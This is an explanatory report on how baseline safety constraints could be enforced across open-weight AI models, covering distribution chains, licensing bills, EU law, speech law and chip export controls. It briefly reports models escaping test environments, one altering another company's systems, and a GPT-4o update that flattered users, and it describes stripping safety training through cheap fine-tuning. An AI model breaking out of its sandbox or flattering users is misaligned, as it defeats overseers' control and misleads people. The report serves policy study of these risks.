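# Enforcing baseline safety constraints on AI models from many independent developers

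## What a baseline constraint is and why published weights make it hard to enforce

An open-weight model is an AI model whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and change. Meta, OpenAI, Alibaba, DeepSeek and many smaller developers publish such models. People often call them open source, usually inaccurately, because most of these developers don't release their training data and code. The best open-weight models trail the best closed models, which companies run only on machines they control. The Singapore Consensus (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026), a research agenda with more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, puts this gap, known as the capability lag, at 3 to 12 months, depending on the capability.

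A baseline constraint is a minimum safety behaviour that every model should show, whoever made it. Three common examples are that a model should refuse to help build a biological weapon, should not produce sexual images of children, and should not carry out a cyberattack on its own. The Singapore Consensus notes that models now outscore experts with doctorates on some benchmarks of biological and chemical misuse. Modified open-weight image generators are already the most common tool for making sexual images of children.

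The cyberattack example is the hardest to define, because defenders need to find the same security holes that attackers do. Even companies that agree on the constraint set its limits in different places. Moonshot AI, a Chinese developer, compared its own model with American rivals on 80 coding tasks, some of them about security. Its *Kimi K3* model card reports that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 switched to a fallback on 13 tasks and refused one more, while the cyber safeguard on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol caught 10. OpenAI's older GPT-5.5 refused three.

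A developer's content policy is much wider than a baseline constraint. It covers swearing, erotic fiction about adults, political opinions, medical advice and anything else the company doesn't want to be associated with. Developers can differ on these without much harm to outsiders. The baseline constraint is the small part that would have to be the same for a large laboratory and for a student who publishes a model. The two are easy to confuse in practice because both appear as refusals, and a user who removes all refusals out of annoyance with the content policy may also remove the baseline constraint.

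### Weights, refusals and the protections around a model

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes a model as layers of simple processing units joined by connections. The strength of each connection is a number called a weight. During pre-training, the first and most expensive stage, the developer feeds the model billions or trillions of examples, and an algorithm adjusts the weights slightly each time the model makes a mistake. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. The result is a file of weights. The file for Moonshot's Kimi K3 contains 2.8 trillion weights and takes up 1.56 terabytes. Anyone with the file and a large enough machine can run the model.

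A pre-trained model has learned a great deal but has little tendency to refuse requests. Developers add that tendency by fine-tuning, which means further training on a small amount of new data. In one common method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, the model writes answers, people rate them, and further training adjusts the weights so that the model produces more answers like the highly rated ones. If raters consistently prefer a refusal to a useful answer about growing a pathogen, the model learns to refuse. Developers also attack their own models with trick requests and train them to refuse those too.

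Training a model to refuse dangerous requests doesn't reliably delete what it knows. The November 2025 update to the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes this kind of training from keeping dangerous material out of the pre-training data. The tendency to refuse is stored in the same weights as everything else the model has learned, and more training can change those weights again. People have already done this many times to make stripped models, which are copies with their safeguards deliberately removed.

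A closed provider can add safeguards beyond the model's own refusals. A system like ChatGPT, which is built around several models, can include filters that read inputs and outputs and block whatever breaks the rules. The provider can also check who its customers are, watch for patterns of misuse and close accounts. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each added stronger protections to new models in 2025, after their own tests could not rule out that the models would help someone make a biological weapon. Each of these safeguards can fail, which is a good reason to use several. The November 2025 update reports that skilled attackers given ten attempts still bypass safeguards about half the time.

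Someone who downloads a model gets only the safeguards built into its weights. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) point out in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* that a developer can publish a filter alongside its weights, but a user can trivially switch it off. The user needs no account, and the developer sees no requests. OpenAI's *gpt-oss model card*, published with the company's 2025 open-weight release, warns that in some contexts those who adopt the models will have to build extra safeguards to match the protections on OpenAI's own products.

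### One model's path to its users

Several other parties usually stand between the developer and the user, each with some power to enforce a constraint. Kimi K2.5, another Moonshot model, illustrates most of them. It is a mixture-of-experts model, which means it sends each token (a word or piece of a word) through only a few of its many sub-networks. It has 1.04 trillion parameters, of which 32 billion are active on any one token.

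The developer, Moonshot, had more power than anyone else, mostly before it published the weights. It chose the training data, decided how much safety training to do and what to test, and could have kept the weights private. After publication, its only remaining control was through the licence.

Developers normally upload their models to a model hub, a site that stores models for download. The main one is Hugging Face, where *Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki and colleagues, 2025) counted more than two million models. A hub can delete a model or make people accept conditions before they download it, but it can't monitor what they do afterwards.

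The modifier comes next. Cursor, an American company that sells a programming assistant, picked Kimi K2.5 as the base for its model Composer 2. The *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) lists three things Cursor measured when choosing a base: how well the model predicted Cursor's own code, how much it knew about coding, and how well it kept track of state. Cursor then trained it further on code and ran large-scale reinforcement learning on programming tasks, with extra rewards for style and communication. A modifier is well placed to enforce a constraint because it can test the altered model before customers use it. It also has reason to test, since even harmless fine-tuning can weaken a model's safeguards.

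Outsiders may not know that a model was built by modifying another, or which one. Cursor launched Composer 2 without mentioning Kimi and confirmed the connection only after users had spotted references to it, according to eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot's Kimi Tech*. A Cursor executive then said the base model accounted for about a quarter of the total computing. This share matters in the European Union, where a modifier can take on a developer's duties. Slaughter and May's *Long awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline*, a law firm's summary, gives the indicative test as whether the modification used more than a third of the computing that went into the original. By the executive's figure, Cursor used about three times as much computing as the original, so it would far exceed that threshold. An ordinary fine-tune uses far less than a third,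 so the person who made it would not take on those duties.

Many models then pass through a compressor, who stores the weights at lower numerical precision so that the model runs on cheaper hardware. Cursor did this itself by training in four-bit and eight-bit number formats. Most people rely on somebody else's compressed copy. Three groups that repackage models in this way accounted for over 22 per cent of recent downloads in the data Longpre and colleagues collected. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025) traces one IBM language model to 146 derivatives, which are models made by changing, merging or compressing another model's weights. Eighteen descend directly from the original, and of these, five are fine-tunes and thirteen are compressed copies. A compressor could check that refusals still work in the smaller version, or decline to compress a model whose refusals have been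 removed.

The host runs the model on its own machines and sells access. For Composer 2, Fireworks AI ran the model during the reinforcement learning, under what Moonshot called "an authorized commercial partnership" in a statement reproduced by the programmer Simon Willison (2026). Requests pass through the host's computers, so it can do nearly everything a closed provider does, including running filters and checking accounts. But a user who finds one host too strict can often switch to another. When Moonshot released the weights of Kimi K3 on 27 July 2026, seven providers were already selling access through a single marketplace (Willison, 2026, *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*).

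The last party is the user, who may skip the host by running the model at home. Few people own the hardware to run a 1.56-terabyte model, but small models run on a laptop, where nobody else can enforce anything.

Kimi K2.5 thus went from a Chinese developer to two American companies, and Cursor's training run used machines in both the United States and Europe. Casper and colleagues see such chains as a problem in themselves, because when many parties work on a model, any of them can introduce a harmful behaviour, and it is then hard to work out who is responsible.

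### Why a release cannot be undone

Casper and colleagues illustrate the point with two OpenAI releases from 2025. On 25 April, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, and the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive acts. The company began to withdraw the update on 28 April, according to its post *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). It could return users to an earlier version whether they wanted it or not, because the only copies of the model were on its own machines.

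In August 2025, OpenAI published the weights of gpt-oss-120b. When Casper and colleagues wrote their paper, the model was being downloaded from Hugging Face over three million times a month. If somebody reported a fault in it, OpenAI could publish a corrected version, ask people to switch, and ask Hugging Face to take down the old one. But it could not change or remove the copies people already had. OpenAI acknowledges in the model card that determined attackers could fine-tune the released models to get past refusals, and that it would have no means to add protections or revoke access.

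Taking a model off a hub is still a significant barrier to casual misusers, according to the 2026 report by Bengio and colleagues, though motivated ones can find a copy elsewhere. The larger difficulty is that the developer of an open-weight model has to get the safeguards right before release, against removal methods that may not exist yet, while a closed provider can patch its model week by week as it learns how people abuse it.

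### Measuring a training run

Several proposals apply only to models above a certain size, and the usual yardstick is the computing that went into training. The unit is the FLOP, one arithmetic operation. A standard rule gives a good estimate:

training computing ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

The six comes from counting operations, as Epoch AI's *Estimation* explains. A model performs about two operations per parameter to process one token, a multiplication and an addition. Working out how to correct each weight takes roughly four more. For a mixture-of-experts model, only the active parameters count.

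For a model with 100 billion active parameters and 15 trillion training tokens, the rule gives 6 × 10¹¹ × 1.5 × 10¹³, or about 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP. PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines* quotes a smaller example from the European Commission's guidelines that also fits the rule, a model with 3.8 billion parameters, 3.3 trillion tokens and 7.5 × 10²² FLOP.

The larger example is just under a legal threshold in the EU. CADE's *European Commission issues guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models* explains that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP may count as posing systemic risk, which brings duties such as continuously assessing risk and reporting serious incidents. Training the example on about 1.7 trillion more tokens would put it over the threshold. An outsider might be unable to tell whether it was over, since even the estimates Epoch AI labels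 "confident" may be off by a factor of three.

By the same formula, fine-tuning the model on 100 million tokens takes about 6 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, or 1/150,000 of the compute used in the original training. A compute threshold that covers the original developer will therefore miss almost everyone who alters the model later.

### Two meanings of "licence"

A release licence is a government's permission to release or deploy a model, similar to the approval a medicine needs before it goes on sale. A developer that released or deployed a model without one would be accountable to the state.

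A use licence sets the contract or copyright terms under which a developer lets others use its weights. OpenAI released gpt-oss under Apache 2.0, a permissive standard licence, together with a usage policy. Moonshot's terms for Kimi K3 require companies that sell access to models and have revenue above 20 million US dollars over twelve months to sign a separate agreement before any commercial use. That clause protects Moonshot's income. Developers could write safety conditions in the same way, but few do. Among the most popular models that Longpre and colleagues examined, models with an acceptable-use policy accounted for about 10 per cent of downloads in 2025, and models with no documented licence accounted for 31 per cent. If someone breaks a use licence, it is up to the developer to notice and sue.

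### Five approaches and what divides them

Proposals for making baseline constraints hold fall into five groups:

- Governments test capable models and grant a release licence before anyone may publish them.
- Governments control the chips and cloud computing that developers need to train such models.
- Developers build safety into the weights in ways that resist removal, and share the results so that smaller developers can adopt them.
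- Developers, hubs and hosts control distribution, through use licences and by refusing to carry stripped models.
- Governments leave weights unrestricted and spend their effort on defences outside the model, such as screening orders for synthetic DNA and patching software faster.

Much of the disagreement among their supporters is about facts. They disagree about whether safeguards survive modification. If safeguards are easy to remove, building them into the weights achieves little, and testing the unmodified model is a poor guide to the copies people will end up using. Another dispute is whether anyone can trace altered copies, since hubs and hosts cannot refuse copies they don't recognise. Supporters also differ on how much computing costs limit who can train capable models, and for how long, because controls on chips depend on that training staying expensive. They disagree too about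 what share of models, or of model use, a constraint must cover before it does any good. For biological weapons, one model without safeguards might be enough to enable an attack if the wrong person had it, whereas for more common abuses it may help a lot to cover most of what people use. Finally, it is disputed whether developers in different countries will accept the same baseline, when a user who dislikes one country's rules can download a model from another.

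## The case for testing and licensing capable models before release

Supporters of release licences want the same rule for every sufficiently capable model, whether its developer sells access to it or publishes the weights. The model would be tested before release, and the developer would fix or withhold it if it proved dangerous.

In a July 2026 statement, Anthropic, which keeps its own leading models closed, argued for mandatory testing of this kind, covering cyber, biological and alignment risks (alignment risk is the risk that a model pursues aims its developers didn't intend). Less capable models, such as those from startups and universities, would be completely exempt. American officials were reportedly considering a ban on American companies using Chinese open-weight models, and critics had accused Anthropic of wanting such a ban to protect its business. Anthropic replied that it had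 never asked for one, and that a ban would miss the people it worries about, since legitimate American businesses are unlikely to be planning biological attacks.

Anthropic says testing should determine whether an open-weight model is too risky, though it clearly expects some will be. Its main example is biology. It fears that a sufficiently capable model could help someone quickly turn widely available materials into a pandemic virus, while building a defence takes years even if all goes well. If that is right, a developer can't release a model first and deal with problems as they appear.

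MacCarthy (2026), in *US Government’s AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, argues for treating open and closed models consistently. During a cybersecurity test, Meta's closed model Muse Spark 1.1 reached the internet through an outside tester's mistake and altered another company's systems. Meta planned to publish the weights of the next version, 1.2. MacCarthy sees no reason for that business decision to exempt version 1.2 from the testing that version 1.1 needed. Moonshot's Kimi K3 also got out of its test environment, although it didn't enter anyone else's systems. This is a good argument against testing open models less than closed ones, but it doesn't show that the same test would be enough for both.

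Licences could also be graded. In *Beyond the Binary*, Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) propose a tiered scheme in which a developer may open a model only as far as it has shown that doing so is safe. Most models would stay freely downloadable. If a frontier model crossed a danger threshold but had clear scientific value, only researchers with verified credentials could download it, much as the UK Biobank controls access to medical data. Others could run experiments on it in a sandbox without getting the weights. Özcan and colleagues accept that some future models may be too dangerous for any open tier, which would leave most of the world without access to them.

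OpenAI advocated licences for powerful models in 2023, according to *Toward a Federal Framework*, a paper from the think tank CSIS. The US government later turned against this kind of regulation, but by December 2026 members of Congress had proposed three bills that would let the government block a dangerous model.

### Which models would need a licence

The simplest trigger for testing and licensing is training compute, because a developer can estimate it before training starts. The July 2026 text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) sets the threshold at 10²⁶ FLOP, ten times the EU's for systemic risk.

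The EU and American training-compute thresholds can both miss capable models. Only the 32 billion parameters that Kimi K2.5 uses on any one token count towards its training compute, so a model of that design would need about 52 trillion training tokens to reach the EU threshold and about 520 trillion to reach the American one. Anthropic says that distillation, or training a new model on a stronger model's outputs, takes much less computing than training from scratch and can bring Chinese developers to within a few months of the American frontier. A distilled model could therefore acquire a dangerous ability while remaining well below both thresholds.

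The obvious remedy is to lower the threshold as training becomes more efficient, so that it covers small models that have caught up with larger ones. However, the July text lets the responsible official raise the threshold but not lower it, which protects small developers from rules meant for large ones.

Toh and Jain (2026), in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, would use compute only as a first indicator and give most weight to direct tests of dangerous capabilities. They also consider how long a system can act without human approval, what field it is for, and its safety record. A model goes in the strictest tier that any of these indicates, so a small model built for biological design could face strict controls even if it cost little to train. The drawback is that someone has to test many models that turn out to be harmless. Starting with a cheap screening test, and fully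 examining only the models that do worryingly well on it, would keep the cost down.

The costs also lead some people to suspect that licences would favour large companies. Farahany reports the objection that rules on open weights might benefit companies like OpenAI, which had gone years without releasing any. Techdirt's *Anthropic Says It’s Against A Ban On Open Weight Models* (2026) accuses Anthropic of wanting to ban everything that makes such models good. A rule that benefits a company can still be right, but the company's interest is a reason to have someone else write the details.

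The FRONTIER Act ties most duties to a developer's size to spare small firms. According to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), a developer needs continuing independent assessment only if, over three years, it had revenue above $5 billion and spent at least $10 billion on AI development. Many open-weight developers will be well below those thresholds. Under an exemption based on capability, like Anthropic's, a small laboratory with a dangerous model would not be exempt, but it would have to pay for the same tests as a company a hundred times its size. Publicly funded testing would be one way to avoid that expense.

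### Testing a model after tampering

Testers can examine a closed model as customers will use it, with its refusals, filters and account checks in place. When they test an open-weight model the same way, they are examining a version that the most dangerous users won't be using. Toh and Jain cite an experiment in which researchers undid the safety training of a 70-billion-parameter Meta model for under $200 of computing. They conclude that a model's passing its tests is weak evidence about its derivatives, which nobody has to test before people use them.

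MacCarthy cites Andrew Yoon of the nonprofit CivAI, who asked a Chinese model stripped of its safeguards how to make poliovirus to start a pandemic, and the model answered. MacCarthy doesn't say whether the answer would have worked, which a licensing test would need to establish.

Opponents argue that testing open-weight models is pointless because users can remove the safeguards. MacCarthy replies that people can also get around the safeguards on closed models, by distilling the models or fine-tuning them through the provider's own service, and that this is no reason to leave safeguards out. That reply is weak because a provider can detect such customers and cut them off, but nobody can do that with a downloaded copy.

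A better answer is for the testers to tamper with the model themselves. They test it as the developer intends to release it, then again after specialists have removed its safeguards and tried to make it as dangerous as they can. The licence then depends mainly on what the model can do, and much less on what it refuses. If the model still can't give meaningful help with a biological weapon, it passes, even if its refusals are easy to remove. If it can, the developer has to remove the ability or show that the safeguards withstand a serious attack. Toh and Jain call survival under adversarial fine-tuning the test that matters for any open-weight release.

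OpenAI did something like this in 2025, when it delayed gpt-oss in July for more safety testing. *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel) recounts that OpenAI deliberately fine-tuned the model to perform malicious tasks under controlled conditions. According to the gpt-oss model card, the tests covered biological and chemical weapons and cyberattacks. OpenAI asked whether an attacker could bring the larger model, gpt-oss-120b, up to the level it calls "High", at which its own rules demand stronger safeguards. It concluded that the altered model fell short of High in both areas, even though the company had used its own training tools, which few attackers could match. OpenAI also asked whether the release would significantly advance the biological capabilities of open models in general. On most of the biological tests, at least one existing open model, unmodified,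 scored close to the altered model. OpenAI published the weights in August.

This test was much more demanding than checking refusals, and the result is reasonable evidence that the release added little danger at the time. But OpenAI set the threshold, ran the tests and made the decision. Özcan and colleagues object to the lack of outside oversight and to the comparison with existing models, which they call a moving target. If each new model is allowed to be slightly more dangerous than the last, the small increases can add up to a large one. Within weeks, DeepSeek and Alibaba released models of similar capability without presenting comparable evaluations, so the next developer had more models to compare its own with.

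A licensing law could close that loophole. The FRONTIER Act's definition of catastrophic risk excludes information that is already publicly accessible in a similar form, but only from a source other than a foundation model (a broadly trained, general-purpose model). A developer could therefore claim this exclusion by citing a textbook, but not by citing a rival's chatbot.

Even a good tampering test shows only what skilled people could get out of a model in the weeks they had it. Copies will circulate for years, and somebody may find a better method or connect the model to better tools. A licensing authority would therefore have to leave a margin by refusing some models that hadn't quite reached the danger level.

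### Who decides, and what happens when a model fails

Özcan and colleagues want government AI safety institutes to develop the thresholds and test methods with specialists in fields such as chemical weapons, and perhaps with security agencies that can supply classified information. They recommend the "safety case", a format the UK's AI Security Institute has worked on. A safety case consists of precise claims about a model's safety, the evidence for them, and an argument connecting the two. A licensing authority that required one would put the burden of proof on the developer.

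In the United States, the likely tester is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department. OpenAI's *A blueprint for a federal framework* says that leading developers already work with CAISI on evaluations before release. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) warns that a testing requirement would be enforceable only to the extent that CAISI had the staff and tools to keep up with every frontier release. It adds that with about five frontier laboratories, government testing could be faster and more independent than a new industry of private assessors. The workload would be heavier if the rule also covered every capable open-weight developer abroad.

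Using private assessors raises the question of who pays them. In October 2026, Politico obtained a draft bill that Anthropic had been showing to lawmakers. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), the bill would let laboratories pay their own evaluators as long as payment didn't depend on the results. The government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of causing more than a billion dollars in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people.

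Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, argued that Anthropic's draft bill might make it legally harder to stop a dangerous release than it is now. Anthropic said it would revise the bill, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*. The draft's use of the word "imminent" is a particular problem for open weights because the danger may appear months after release, when someone strips a model's safeguards and a person with bad intentions finds the altered version. By then, an order to block the model is useless.

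A developer whose model failed could retrain it and try again, accept a more restricted tier, or withhold the weights. MacCarthy adds that reviews are ineffective unless the government also bans models that fail. The usual objection is that published weights spread around the world within minutes, so a ban would stop only people who obey the law. He answers that most people get weights from model hubs and run them on rented cloud machines, both of which American law can reach, and that a ban would make a dangerous model as unattractive to ordinary companies as anything else on the dark web. He concedes that a ban would not easily reach companies and machines abroad, and proposes cooperating with China to address this. The main advantage of testing early is that if a model fails before anyone has published it, there are no public copies to control.

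### What European law requires

The EU's AI Act requires testing for the largest models, but developers do not need a licence to release a model or publish its weights. Article 52 gives a developer two weeks to notify the European Commission once its model passes the compute threshold above which models are presumed to pose systemic risk. The developer can argue in that notification that its model is an exception.

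Under Article 53, a developer that publishes its model's weights, architecture and usage information under a free and open-source licence doesn't have to prepare the technical documentation that other developers must provide to regulators and to companies building on the model. It must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data. A licence like Kimi K3's, which requires large sellers to sign a separate commercial agreement, probably doesn't qualify as free and open source.

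The exemption ends once a model poses systemic risk, and its developer then has the same duties as the developer of a closed model. Article 55 requires the developer to evaluate the model (including by adversarial testing), assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect the model against theft and attack. Özcan and colleagues add that, because open-weight models are hard to monitor after release, the code of practice accompanying the Act emphasises safeguards and documentation beforehand.

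Removing a model's safeguards takes a tiny fraction of the computing used to train it, far below the one-third threshold at which someone who modifies a model becomes a "provider" with a developer's duties. In practice, these rules can address models whose safeguards have been removed only through the original developer's assessment before release, and only if that assessment includes tests for tampering.

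The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. Articles 92 and 93 allow it to evaluate a model itself, require the developer to reduce a risk, and restrict, withdraw or recall the model. Article 101 sets fines of up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher. A recall can't reach downloaded copies of an open-weight model, so the Commission has to rely mostly on the threat of a fine to make developers comply before release.

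### The American review and three bills

The United States began with federal reviews of new frontier models, which President Trump set up by executive order in mid-2026. Roll Call describes the reviews as voluntary, but MacCarthy calls them voluntary in name only, since a company that refuses has to worry about export controls or some other retaliation.

The government has published little about the programme, but it apparently leaves out open-weight models. MacCarthy partly attributes this to a campaign by Nvidia and a new trade group, the Little Tech Association, against restrictions on Chinese open models. If he is right about the exclusion, the government does not review the one kind of model that nobody can withdraw after release. He also thinks the exclusion wastes leverage, because Chinese developers would have a reason to cooperate if every model had to pass a review before entering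 the American market.

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three proposals in Congress that would go further, none of which is law. Each would create a new regulator in the Commerce Department.

| Bill | Who tests | What can stop a release |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Independent verification organisations | An order from the Commerce Department |
| MONITOR Act | Independent verification organisations | No approval, no release |
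| SAFE AI Act | Government evaluators inside the companies | A decision by the Commerce Secretary |

The FRONTIER Act comes from Lori Trahan, a Democrat, who wrote the original version with Jay Obernolte, a Republican. The July text covers open weights. It defines deployment as making a model available for others to use, modify or copy, and lists releasing weights among the changes that can require a new risk assessment. A company that first sold access to a frontier model and later published the weights could therefore have to publish a second report on its risks. However, having to publish a report is not the same as needing permission to release a model, and the revised version contains no binding federal safety standards, according to Hashim and colleagues.

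The July version's power to suspend a model works better for closed models than for open-weight ones. The Commerce Secretary could suspend a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk, for up to 45 days on a preliminary finding and 90 days on a full one, renewable only on fresh evidence. These limits protect companies from a careless or vindictive government. If a developer had already released the weights, though, the order could stop only further downloads from that developer, not the use of existing copies.

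Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, introduced on 3 December, is the closest of the three to what supporters of release licences want. It would require developers of advanced models to get approval before release, when a refusal can still keep the weights private.

The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft from two Democrats and a Republican, proposes the strictest testing. Government staff would test models even before companies used them internally, and the models would have to meet government standards. Developers would also be liable for unintended actions by their models against third parties. Open-weight developers will want to know whether that covers copies that others have altered. Most of the measures would take effect only after 18 months, although the Secretary could issue emergency orders almost immediately. With a capability lag of 3 to 12 months, open-weight models could overtake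 the best closed models of December 2026 before routine testing starts.

Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* reports that a 2025 bill would have prohibited the deployment of a covered model, explicitly including open-source release, unless the developer was complying with a federal evaluation programme. Developers would have had to hand over weights, code and training data on request.

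### Whether weights are protected speech

Any American licence for releasing open weights would face a free-speech challenge under the First Amendment. Courts are especially hostile to prior restraint, which requires people to get the government's permission before publishing. If weights count as speech, a release licence looks a lot like prior restraint.

The main precedent concerns encryption. Daniel Bernstein, a mathematics doctoral student at Berkeley, sued after the State Department refused him permission under its export rules to share an encryption algorithm. According to Lawfare, a legal publication, the district court held that his paper and source code were both speech, and that the restriction on them was an unconstitutional prior restraint. Campaigners often shorten this to "code is speech". *The open weight paradox*, a post on the forum LessWrong, treats the precedent as a real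 obstacle to any licence for publishing weights.

The court's reasoning about source code may not extend to weights, because it relied on source code being a language that people write and read. People don't read the 2.8 trillion numbers in Moonshot's model to learn the company's views. Another article in Lawfare argues that language models deserve protection anyway because they are models of expressive activity. Laws that regulate them would then have to survive strict scrutiny, which requires the government to show a compelling interest and a narrowly drawn rule. The article acknowledges that this argument is contestable and that even strict scrutiny wouldn't put AI beyond regulation.

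Lawfare's *AI Safety Laws Are Not (Necessarily) a First Amendment Problem* replies that a model's output often isn't a message from one person to another. ChatGPT may say that Paul was the best Beatle when neither the user nor anyone at OpenAI agrees. This seems the better argument about outputs, but it doesn't fully settle the status of the weights, which a person chooses to publish. The article accepts that some laws on AI systems and their weights could still be unconstitutional.

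*A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* (Vagle, 2026) gives the most practical advice, which is to assume that courts might treat weights as speech and to build protections for speech into the licence from the start. The Supreme Court set the requirements for licensing speech in *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), a film censorship case. The censor must decide quickly, bear the burden of proof, and get the matter before a judge promptly. The emergency powers in the July FRONTIER text already include similar protections, since orders expire, the Commerce Secretary bears the burden of proof, and hearings are expedited. A licence based on MONITOR would need similar deadlines, and testers would have to meet them for every release.

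An American licence would probably have to cover only the baseline constraint. A government that withholds a licence because a tampered model gave real help with a pathogen can point to a compelling interest and a narrow rule. It would find it much harder to defend a licence that also covered swearing or political opinions.

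## The case for controlling chips, cloud computing and exports

An American release licence would give the US government little direct control over a company that trains and publishes a model in Beijing. But that company needs many advanced chips, and most of the best ones are American designs. Supporters of export controls want governments to use that dependence to influence developers outside the reach of their safety laws.

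Chips are much easier to control than software. They must be manufactured, shipped and powered, and very few companies can manufacture them. Nvidia designs most AI chips, TSMC in Taiwan manufactures most of the advanced ones, and TSMC depends on machines that only the Dutch company ASML makes. American export law also covers many chips that foreign factories make with American technology. Sherman (2026) points out in *Why AI models like Claude Fable and Mythos defy traditional export control* that controls on intangible goods such as software and data have historically fared far worse than controls on physical ones.

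The machines are also concentrated in a few countries. Vinicius Santana Gomes, an adviser to the government of Brazil's Federal District, cites 2025 estimates that the United States had about three quarters of the world's AI computing clusters by performance, and China about 15 per cent (his paper, *The open weight paradox*, has the same title as the LessWrong post on free speech). If only a few companies can train a capable model, only those companies have to agree on a baseline constraint, which makes any of the other approaches easier.

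### The November 2026 rule on rented chips

Until recently, a Chinese company that couldn't buy an advanced chip could often rent one legally. In 2009 the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs export controls, said that providing computing through the cloud wasn't an export. It reaffirmed this in 2014, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). A data centre in Malaysia could therefore let a Chinese developer use chips that nobody could have shipped to that developer without a licence.

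A new rule closes much of this gap. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), a company needs a licence to export, re-export or transfer advanced AI chips anywhere in the world if it knows they are going to a data centre that will give "significant" computing to certain firms. This applies to firms whose headquarters or ultimate parent company is in Macau or in Country Group D:5, the American list of arms-embargoed countries, which includes China, Russia, Iran and Cuba. The rule therefore still applies if a Chinese company rents through a Singaporean subsidiary. Officials will decide applications case by case.

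"Significant" means more than 12 million units of aggregate total processing performance, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), another law firm's account. The unit multiplies a chip's speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the number of bits in each operation. For the 16-bit arithmetic common in training, the threshold works out as:

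12,000,000 ÷ 16 = 750,000 trillion operations per second

That is roughly 760 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which went on sale in 2022. If 40 per cent of the chips' capacity went to useful work, which is typical, a training run of 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP, just below the EU's threshold for systemic risk, would take nearly a year. A Chinese developer can still rent enough computing power to train a respectable model slowly, but not to compete at the frontier.

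Several details make the threshold harder to avoid. Morrison Foerster explains that it also applies across "linked" data centres, meaning sites networked to work as one, so an operator can't avoid it by splitting a large cluster between two buildings. If a data centre imports chips for some other purpose and later starts serving a Chinese developer above the threshold, it needs a licence then. A seller also can't avoid the control by building the chips into a foreign-made server, because the control lacks the exemption that export law often gives foreign products with a small share of American content.

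The rule also requires a licence to ship advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, whoever the customer is, because the bureau considers the risk of diversion there higher than normal. Chips for companies with American headquarters or an American ultimate parent are exempt if the exporter files reports. *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) says these reports are monthly. Countries that tolerate evasion could face import restrictions or tighter licensing.

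Factories and packagers already have to presume that certain advanced chips are meant for data centres and need a licence. The rule also gives designers based in countries that face a licence requirement fewer ways to rebut that presumption when they order chips from factories outside their own country.

The data-centre control exempts commercial recommender systems, such as those that choose posts on social media or products in an online shop. The bureau says they don't pose the same threat. The exemption is sensible, but a customer could use the same chips to train a language model, so somebody has to check what the customer is running.

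The rule took effect on 19 November 2026 as an "interim final" rule, and the bureau is accepting comments until 19 January 2027. Data centres that were already serving firms from the listed countries above the threshold have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence if they want to continue. Qualifying shipments already on their way have about a month to arrive.

It is too early to know how much training the rule will prevent. The research firm SemiAnalysis has counted $12.58 billion of AI cloud business that customers or suppliers delayed or cancelled after the rule, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026). The firm expects that Chinese laboratories may move training to China and use overseas machines to run the finished models. If so, the rule will hinder them somewhat, but it will also leave American officials with even less influence over how they train.

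### What a chip could report about a training run

The November rule relies on companies to investigate their customers. ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (2026) reports that overseas data centres serving firms from the listed countries must identify their end users. A dishonest operator can lie about who those users are, whereas with hardware verification some of the evidence would come from the chip.

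The simplest version is location verification. Each chip holds a secret key that identifies it. A trusted server sends the chip a message, and the chip signs it with this key and sends it back. Since no signal travels faster than light, a reply within 10 milliseconds shows that the chip is at most 1,500 kilometres from the server, and several servers can narrow down its location. Nvidia developed similar optional software in 2025. ABC News reports that some senators want the Commerce Department to track AI chips, but that was still a proposal in November 2026.

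This could detect a chip moved from Malaysia to China, but not a Chinese developer remotely using a chip in Malaysia, because the chip would be where it was supposed to be. It also can't reveal anything about a model's safety training.

Metering would measure how much computing a customer does. Cloud companies already count hours of use for billing. A meter for regulators would also have to detect when many chips were working together on one training run, perhaps from the traffic between them, and add up their operations. The American government proposed requiring cloud companies to report foreign customers who trained large models that could be used for malicious hacking, but the rule never took effect.

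A meter could show that a developer had crossed a compute threshold without telling anyone. It would be almost useless for checking whether a developer had done safety training, since a fine-tune like the 100-million-token one described earlier would barely change the readings.

A more ambitious option is attestation, in which the chip signs a statement about what software it is running and an outsider can check the signature. Nvidia's recent data-centre chips can already do this for their own firmware and settings, as part of a feature called confidential computing, which hides a customer's work from the owner of the machine.

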